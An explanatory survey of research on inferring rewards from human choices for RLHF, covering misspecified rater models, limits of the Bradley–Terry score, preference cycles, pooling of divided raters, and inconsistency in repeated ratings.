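Every model of human choice is at least slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one pessimistic and one optimistic theorem about this.

The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any dataset and any assumed model of human behaviour, there could be a person who behaves arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, and whose most likely actions are the ones observed, but for whom the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

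In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown θ determines which end of the range they value. The person matches the assumed model with one exception: if θ is below 0.001, they greatly overrate a tiny interval around one particular number. The interval is so narrow that this bias hardly changes their behaviour overall. But if that number is 1 and a person with θ below 0.001 picks it, the learner infers that θ is close to 1.

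Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions in the dataset. The construction doesn't directly apply to a rater choosing between two answers, because there is no narrow interval to which a large bias could be confined when there are only two options.

The optimistic theorem assumes log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of the probability of each choice, plotted against the reward, always curves downwards, like a hill with a single peak. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with ice cream flavours: if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them prefer vanilla. The condition can fail even for sensible behaviour. In a small grid they describe, going up is the best move if the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is in between. When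 the condition holds, with a curvature of at least c,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL(real choices ‖ choices the model predicts from the true reward).

The limit on the squared reward error is proportional to the divergence, which measures the error in the model of the person. A better model therefore guarantees a tighter limit, but halving the limit on the reward error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

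The Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition as long as the score gap stays within some limit. Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking A. This is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 at 99 to 1. In the earlier case, headings are worth nothing but 73% of raters choose them. Given the true value, the model would predict an even split, so the divergence is 0.11. The lowest curvature between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is 0.197, so by the theorem the squared error is at most 1.13. The actual error is one point, so the squared error is 1, close to that bound.

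However, the developer can't calculate this limit from the labels, because the right-hand side compares the raters' choices with what the model would predict from their true reward, which is unknown. In the headings example, the model fits the labels perfectly even though its gap is wrong. The theorem is therefore a good reason to improve models of raters, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the theorem provides no way to tell whether a model has improved.

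Hong and colleagues used simulations to test how errors in the assumed model of human behaviour affect the inferred reward. In three gridworlds, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from the behaviour of simulated people who could also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay in the way, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished training. In every case, small errors in the assumed model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

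They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who didn't allow properly for gravity and so tended to crash before reaching pads that were off to one side. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gradually mixed it into the assumed model, which started as a near-optimal pilot. The inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate as the model became more human. This is encouraging, but each test had only one unknown number, and the experimenters knew its true value.

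### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the distance Hong and colleagues use to measure error in the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten changes this distance a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same. A reward and its negative can be very close by this distance if both are tiny, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is 0 when two rewards rank every policy identically and 1 when they are exact opposites. By this measure, no continuous model of behaviour, including Boltzmann rationality, can guarantee that a small error about behaviour leads to a small error in the reward.

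If A scores 0.01 higher than B, raters pick A 50.25% of the time, and if it scores 0.01 lower, they pick it 49.75% of the time. When two answers score this close together, an error of half a percentage point in the model's predicted rate can therefore reverse their ranking. The reversal does little harm if raters barely care which answer they get, but much more if they care a lot and can hardly tell the answers apart, so that β is close to zero.

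Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor γ can produce a reward almost unrelated to the true one. A reward can give a bonus Φ for entering a situation and take it back on leaving, adjusted for the delay, by adding γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to each step. The bonuses and deductions cancel for anyone who discounts at exactly γ, so they don't affect behaviour. But an error of 0.01 in the learner's γ leaves 0.01 × Φ uncancelled. Φ can be any size, and a bonus of 1,000 leaves a spurious reward of 10 points. Errors about how the environment responds to actions have a similar effect.

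Hong and colleagues also show that an error in γ has at most a proportional effect on behaviour, and so a limited effect on the inferred reward. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one set of reward parameters, while the theorem allows any reward function. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, provided the true reward isn't among them. A proportional limit can also be very loose. With the five actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factor of 0.98 used in the gridworlds, it allows behaviour to diverge by up to about 100,000 times the error in γ. Errors in γ matter when raters compare clips or an agent's unfinished work, but not when they compare single, complete answers, because then they aren't discounting anything.

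*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that some errors in modelling the rater are harmless. A learner that assumes the wrong β in the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly. If the learner only needs to find the best behaviour, the Boltzmann model works for any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions remain the most common in every situation, whereas a model that assumes perfect choice works only if the rater makes no mistakes.

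For a single pair of answers, the score gap has the right sign as long as most labels favour the better answer. The size of the gap may still be wrong, and the trained policy depends on it. A bias is most dangerous when it makes most labels favour the worse answer.

### When irrationality helps

Perfect raters would in some ways be less informative than real ones. A rater with infinite β always picks the better option, whether it is slightly or far better. A rater who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes picks it more often as the gap in reward widens, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that, in some choices between two options, Boltzmann-rational behaviour reveals the reward completely while perfectly rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

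Systematic biases can also help a learner infer what someone wants. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving simulations, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they valued speed. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged in most cases, but swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them. The learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. Guessing would give an average log loss of 1.39, where lower is better. The learner scored 1.38 with the seven-step driver, 0.82 with the five-step driver and 0.69 with the three-step driver. Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random tasks, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, seven of the eight were, at some strength, more informative about the reward than perfect rationality.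 The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses.

These gains depend on the learner knowing which bias the person has. When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, suppose a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this as a choice between the two, so it infers that the distant reward can't be much better, even though the person never considered it.

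However, the learner's model of the rater did not have to be exact. It often still beat the Boltzmann assumption when the type of bias was known but its strength was not, or when one form of short-sightedness was modeled as another. A developer who knows the main bias among raters but can't measure it precisely may therefore still benefit from modeling it.

All of these results come from simulated people. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't check the method against real people's rewards, because they would first have to infer those rewards from what the people did or said. Any error in their assumptions about the people's biases would then also affect the rewards they were checking against.

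### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn how a person plans instead of assuming a particular bias in advance. This is impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the researchers already know what the person wants in some of the tasks.

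In the second version, a neural network first learns to predict a person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards, which teaches it how the person plans. The researchers then keep the network fixed and search for the reward that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in a new task. They tested this on simulated people who were, for example, overconfident, short-sighted or easily tempted by nearby rewards.

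Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the gain was much smaller than the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a neural network that approximates one. The loss was large even when Shah and colleagues supplied some of the true rewards. They attributed the limited gain to their network being more brittle than exact planning. If they are right, better networks might help.

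A developer could try something similar with raters by including pairs with known right answers, measuring how raters get them wrong, and correcting the other labels accordingly. This relies on people making the same kinds of mistakes across tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different kinds of task. A rater's errors in checking arithmetic may reveal little about the same rater's errors in judging medical advice. Questions with known answers are also hardest to find where the developer most needs human judgment.

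### Raters who are still learning

People often discover what they like by trying things, but the work described so far treats a person's way of choosing as fixed. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who watches films in several genres before realising that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumes the early choices reflect this person's taste would misjudge it. In their model, the learner sees the reward from each choice, but an observer sees only the choices.

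A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as this learner by assuming that its latest choice was the best one. But the observer can't work out how the other options compare. If the learner picks option 1 every time, the other options might be worthless or just as good.

A learner who chooses by the Boltzmann rule, and whose estimates of the rewards become accurate, reveals much more. This learner never entirely stops choosing inferior options, and picks the worse ones less often. The observer can count how often the learner picks each option and calculate

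score = (1/β) × log(share of choices) + a constant.

If the learner improves quickly enough, the observer's average error also shrinks towards zero. The observer has to know β to get the scale right, and needs a lot of data if the learner rarely picks some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that this model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because it requires the learner's estimates to become exact.

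The same calculation shows how raters' inexperience affects the estimated gap. Suppose raters guess on their first 100 comparisons of a pair, then pick A 73% of the time. The estimated gap is 0.88 instead of 1 after 1,000 labels, and 0.99 after 10,000. But in reward-modelling datasets, each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so later labels can't offset an early mistake about that answer unless the model generalises from similar answers.

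If a rater's labels drift over time, a developer could discard the early ones or give them less weight. This makes sense if the rater is getting better at recognising what they wanted all along. But the labels could drift in the same way if the rater is getting tired, picking up the developer's expectations or changing their mind.

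## Can one score represent what raters prefer?

Even raters who know what they want and rarely make mistakes can have preferences that no single score expresses. Score gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula add up, so the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In terms of odds, this means

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C).

If raters pick A over B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B over C 80% of the time (odds of 4), then under the formula they must pick A over C 86% of the time (odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6).

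This is much stricter than transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, list three versions of transitivity for choices that involve chance. In the example above, the weak version requires raters to pick A over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 60%, and the strong version at least 80%. The weak version is enough to rank the outputs. If raters picked A over C 55% of the time, the outputs could still be ranked, but no set of scores could reproduce all three rates.

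Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, because its purpose is to identify the better answer. That is true if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. But in RLHF, the sizes of the gaps between scores also affect the trained policy. The argument also assumes that a correct ranking exists, and sometimes none does.

### What fitting recovers when the formula is false

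Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the formula fits if and only if every output can be assigned a positive number h that meets one condition. For every pair of outputs A and B, the number of labels that favour A over B, divided by the number that favour B over A, must equal h(A)/h(B). The score is then log h. The ratios for A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore multiply to 1, because every h cancels.

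Developers can make their data meet this condition by drawing the winning and losing answers independently from two separate sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula always fits such data. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more likely the first source is to produce it than the second. But this score measures resemblance to the strong model's answers, which may not be what people prefer.

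When the condition fails, fitting still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average over compared pairs of KL(actual choice rate ‖ predicted choice rate).

Fitting therefore finds the closest Bradley–Terry model to the raters' choices, and pairs that raters compare more often count for more.

Suppose raters pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The three ratios, each 70/30, multiply to 12.7 instead of 1, so no set of scores fits all three preference rates. The table shows how the result with unlimited labels would depend on how often raters compare C with A.

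| C–A comparisons, relative to each other pair | Learned ranking | Gap between neighbours | Predicted rate of A over C (truth: 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 0.85 | 84% |
| One tenth as many | A, B, C | 0.63 | 78% |
| Half as many | A, B, C | 0.20 | 60% |
| Equally many | Three-way tie | 0 | 50% |
| Twice as many | C, B, A | 0.16 | 42% |

The raters are the same in every row, but the learned ranking goes from one order to its reverse. The first row is the most worrying because the model perfectly fits every label it has seen, so nothing in the training data reveals the problem. If the base policy gives the three answers equally often, training at η = 5 makes it give A more than 98% of the time, even though 70% of raters would choose C instead.

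Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, for pairs drawn independently from one policy. The fitted scores correctly predict each output's average win rate against the sampled outputs. But if the formula can't capture the raters' preferences, there is always another policy that produces the same outputs in different proportions and leads to different score gaps. So when developers train in rounds and collect new comparisons from the updated policy each time, the best-fitting scores can change between rounds even if no rater has changed their mind.

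Ordinary reward-modelling data can't directly show whether preferences form cycles. A cycle only appears if raters compare at least three answers with one another, and most answers appear in a single comparison. Raters in the study by Ouyang and colleagues compared more answers, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

### Cycles in one person and in a group

The classic evidence for cycles within one person's preferences is a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered people pairs of gambles from a series in which the prize fell slightly at each step while the chance of winning rose slightly. Some people took the bigger prize when the two gambles were neighbours, since the chances looked about the same, but took the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends of the series. Tversky had selected these participants because they seemed to choose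 this way in a preliminary session, so the experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but not that they are common.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober reanalysed Tversky's data and other studies in 2011, and concluded that much of the evidence was consistent with transitive preferences. They argued that a person might always choose from a coherent ranking, but that the ranking might change from one choice to the next. Any ranking of three options can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so if a person always chooses from a ranking, the rates for these three choices can add up to at most 200%. Rates of 65% each would pass this test, even though the person's most frequent choices form a cycle.

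The person may therefore be coherent, but a single score still can't represent their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no set of scores produces rates of 65% around a cycle, whether the person has circular preferences or switches between coherent rankings.

Groups can produce cycles even if every member has a fixed ranking. Munos and colleagues give an example with three raters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
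|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | C | A | B |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century. The three rates here add up to 200%, the maximum possible when each rater has a coherent ranking. The 70% rates in the earlier example add up to 210%, so if the same group judged every pair, at least a tenth of its members would individually have circular preferences.

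There is little direct evidence about how common cycles are in human preference labels. Okahara and colleagues explain that counting three-way cycles is a poor measure because the count is not unique and doesn't always rise as preferences move further from transitivity. Their real-world data come from dominance contests between animals. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies cycles among chatbot answers, but constructs them artificially from a dataset that rates each answer on several qualities.

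### What a pooled score leaves out

A single score can misrepresent a group even when the group's preferences contain no cycles. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when raters compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores rank outputs by Borda count, which is an output's average chance of beating the alternatives. A well-known voting rule also ranks options by Borda count.

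Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, but B gets the highest score because it always beats C. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, therefore changes which answer the policy learns to give.

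Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit this rule by misreporting their preferences. In the example, if the raters who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would rank first. To do this reliably, a rater would need to know roughly how others were voting, which is unlikely for contractors working alone but more plausible for an organised group of users.

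Pooling labels also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, slightly inconveniences most customers but is very valuable to a few. Suppose including it makes 80% of customers worse off by one point and the other 20% better off by 20 points. Including it is then worth an average of 3.2 points per customer, but 80% of labels favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

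They prove that if each rater picks the answer they value more, no method can always recover the order of the answers' average values from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Comparisons do give the right order in some cases, such as when each rater's deviation from the average is random, with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one topic. Ignoring how strongly raters prefer an answer can also be an advantage, since a method that gave full weight to strength might let a few people with extreme preferences decide what everyone sees.

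Raters make fewer errors when the gap in value between two answers is wider, so their error rates could in principle restore some of this information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much this helps. In their model, each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by their own Bradley–Terry formula, with rationality coefficient β. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves.

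Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5, and about a fifth of people value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The fifth nearly always pick A, while the others pick against it only slightly more often than not, so every pair of answers splits evenly. A is worth about 2.5 times as much on average as any other answer, but if each person labels one pair, nothing in the labels singles it out. With many possible answers, the distortion of any method that uses one comparison per person is at least

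(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. With several comparisons from each person, the same limit applies to any method that avoids favouring an answer that loses to all the others.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues describe a case with three answers, A, B and C, in which nearly all comparisons involve C. Almost everyone values C at 1, A at 1/β and B at 0, while a tiny minority values only B. At β = 10, one person in 5,000 is enough for B to beat C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the policy can give C, but if the base policy almost never produces C, the KL penalty leaves only A and B as realistic options. RLHF then chooses B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

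This worst case depends on raters comparing answers very different from those the base policy tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do under a KL constraint when the comparisons come from the base policy itself. Such a mismatch seems more likely when a team uses a reward model that others trained on answers from different systems.

Comparisons also conceal which groups the raters fall into. Suppose half of raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The natural compromise is B in the first case and A in the second, but anonymous pairs can't distinguish the two cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), attributes to Qin and colleagues the general result that identifying types of rater requires rankings of at least three answers.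 Developers who collect longer rankings and then split them into anonymous pairs therefore discard useful information.

### Replacing the single score

One response is to predict each comparison from both answers together, which allows for cycles. The simplest such models read the two answers side by side, but comparing every pair in a large set is expensive. The general preference model that Huang and colleagues build on instead gives each answer several numbers. In the two-number version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and

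log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. Each pair of numbers can be drawn as an arrow. Three arrows of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, give almost the same cycle as the earlier example, with each answer beating the next 70% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that a model of this kind with a fixed number of dimensions can't always represent both a complicated cycle and an answer that beats everything in it. Their hybrid model solves this by adding an ordinary score gap to the cyclic part. They tested all three approaches on RewardBench 2, which mainly tests whether reward models can pick the best of four answers. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the best version of each approach.

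| Language model used | Bradley–Terry | General model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

The gains are small, and they don't show that cycles were the problem. A benchmark with known right answers mostly tests whether a model can identify them, and a single score can represent whether an answer is right. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part of their trained model didn't meet the condition that would make it purely cyclic, so it may have learned some ordinary ranking information too. In a separate test, they used the same algorithm to train policies on preference models built from Gemma-2B. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the policy trained on the general model had a win rate of 42.1% on a set of hard prompts, compared with 40.9% for the policy trained on the Bradley–Terry model.

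A developer who allows for cycles also needs a new training goal, because there may be no best answer. Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning, which looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the three-way cycle, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. Nash learning uses the preference model's prediction for each pair directly, so with unlimited data the resulting policy doesn't depend on how often raters compared each pair. The preference model must still extrapolate to pairs that raters never compared.

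Munos and colleagues argue that this approach suits a divided population better. In one example, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If one type goes from slightly less common to slightly more common than the others, a policy that maximises the learned score switches entirely from one answer to another, while the Nash policy barely changes. A KL penalty would make this switch more gradual, since tiny score gaps have little effect on the policy at moderate optimisation pressure.

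In the theory of Gölz and colleagues, Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, even with a KL constraint. But comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer, and Nash learning doesn't recover that. If one answer wins a majority against every alternative, unconstrained Nash learning always gives that answer, whether the majority is 51% or 99%. In the Pell Grant example, it would still leave the information out.

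The experimental evidence is limited. Munos and colleagues trained several versions of Nash learning on a summarisation task, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat an RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time, while a version trained only against the starting model beat that baseline 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say the experiments were not meant to show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, partly because the two methods relied on different learned models.

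Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score for each answer with a distribution of scores, which is wide when raters seem to disagree about the answer. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, with no record in the training data of which criterion each rater had used. The distributions reflected this conflict. In one version, differences between answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone.

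They then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Their best distributional model did so 13.4% of the time when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, a cautious rule that penalises answers whose value is disputed. When the same model used the average instead, the rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from the cautious rule. The distributional model predicted which answer raters found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The experiment did not test chatbots trained on these reward models.

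Caution is appropriate when being helpful could cause harm, but it could make the Pell Grant problem worse by penalising information that only some people value. A reward model that also accounts for who is judging would handle that case better, because a chatbot could then mention the grant to the students who need it. Developers would need to record who gave each label, collect enough labels from each person or group, and know something about the user when the chatbot answers. This approach doesn't help when everyone has to receive the same answer, because someone then has to decide how much weight to give each group's preferences.

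## Do raters give the same answer when asked again?

The methods in the last section all treat a label as a record of the rater's preference. One way to check this is to ask the same person the same question twice. If the rater had a view and hasn't changed it, the answers should usually match. Reward-modelling datasets rarely allow this check because raters seldom see the same pair twice, so most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and gambling experiments, along with a few recent studies of AI data.

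### Answers without settled preferences

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, an American election survey asked the same people the same policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that on a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. People's 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers as accurately as their 1958 answers did. If opinions had drifted gradually, the longer gap should have made prediction harder. Converse concluded that on each issue, some people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered at random, often because they had never thought about the question. These random answers are called non-attitudes.

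If 65% of people give the same answer when asked again, and those without an opinion are equally likely to take either side, then 30% have a stable opinion and half of the other 70% repeat their answer by chance. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply based on the same surveys, rejects the view that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argues that people with true attitudes can still vary in their answers.

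The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose everyone leans to one side, with half the population on each, and each person has a 77% chance of giving the answer they lean towards. Agreement between any two surveys is again 65%, however far apart they are. If Converse's hard core is also evenly divided, this population and his produce exactly the same pattern of answers over three surveys. Even a fourth survey would show little difference. 39% of people would give the same answer all four times in Converse's population, compared with 36% in this one. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that someone had no opinion.

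Preferences can also depend on the form of the question. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose one bet from each pair, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. 127 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

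Carelessness should produce both kinds of reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. They repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real money and had three chances to consider each answer. These students still reversed 56% of their choices of the safer bet and 11% of their choices of the riskier one. Their paper *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same effect among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

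Someone could make the same choice and name the same price every time, so repeating either question would not reveal that the choice and the price conflict. The conflict appears only when the answers to both questions are compared. Reward learning datasets also ask different kinds of questions. Some ask raters to compare two answers and others ask them to rate one answer on a scale, and the two methods could rank the same answers differently.

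Wording has similar effects. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, cites Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 work on framing. People choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. The order of the options can also change their choices. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

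### Why a noise model cannot tell the cases apart

A rater may have no preference, may construct one on the spot, or may misread the question. Some misreadings are lapses of attention, but others are consistent, as when one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling each problem differently.

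| Behind the label | Same question again | Same question, reworded | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Answer varies at random | Answer varies at random | Discard the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Often the same answer, if the same features stand out | Answer can shift in a predictable direction | Improve the question and interpret the label with caution |
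| Lapse of attention | Answer often changes | Answer often changes | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Consistent misreading | Same answer | Same answer, unless the new wording corrects the misreading | Define the criterion |

The Bradley–Terry formula represents all of these as a rate of choosing A over B, and very different raters can produce the same rate, as the earlier example of a 73% preference showed. Suppose a rater picks the warmer of two answers 90% of the time when the instructions emphasise tone, and 40% of the time when they emphasise accuracy. If half of the labels come from each version of the instructions, the warmer answer wins 65% of the time and scores 0.62 points higher. That single gap doesn't show that the rater usually prefers the other answer when the instructions emphasise accuracy.

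Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a model with added parameters for each rater, question or wording could fit the inconsistencies. They also accept that if a rater picks A in 75% of contexts after weighing legitimate considerations, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But they object that the developer can't tell from a better fit whether to train on the variation, remove it or rewrite the question. To decide, the developer needs data from repeating the question with something changed, such as the date or the wording.

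### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for near-repeats in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Both use scales of about 100 points. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

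Both counts include many pairs that a perfectly consistent person could rate differently. In PRISM, the similarity cutoff applied to the prompts, not the chatbot's answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the person was rating two different answers, which may well have deserved different scores.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers coded one prompt as more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the person gave the higher score to the prompt coded as more harmful, as expected.

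An appendix reports a very different rate for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. The paper also reports that a typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, a figure that seems to come from this larger pool. None of these figures is a good estimate of how often a rater's preference is unstable.

A stricter comparison in PRISM included only repeat ratings where the person, prompt, answer and chatbot were all the same. In 44 cases, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers classified these cases by hand.

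| Classification | Cases | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" that offers help | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | An answer that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 |

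These cases show that people sometimes give very different ratings to the same text, but not how often, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical pairs received similar ratings. The 57% classed as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, and they take this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But they classified cases this way partly because they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking, and that a highly unstable constructed preference could look the same as a non-attitude. The match also didn't require the earlier conversation to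 be the same, so some people may have judged the same reply in a different context.

The PluriHarms data provide a more direct test of wording. One researcher judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words. Across these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. The results for each pair are more informative than the overall rate:

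| Subject of both prompts | People whose ratings differed by over 30 points | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 24.2% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

Individual raters were almost equally inconsistent about the app and the reactor. For the app, their differences nearly cancelled out, leaving the averages for the two wordings about one point apart. For the reactor, most of the movement was downward, and the average fell by 15 points. More raters would give a more precise average for each wording, but they wouldn't remove the 15-point gap. The two reactor prompts may also not be equivalent, since someone could read "maximise power" as a less hostile aim than ignoring alarms.

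### Does removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters into two halves by how consistent they were. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. They also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

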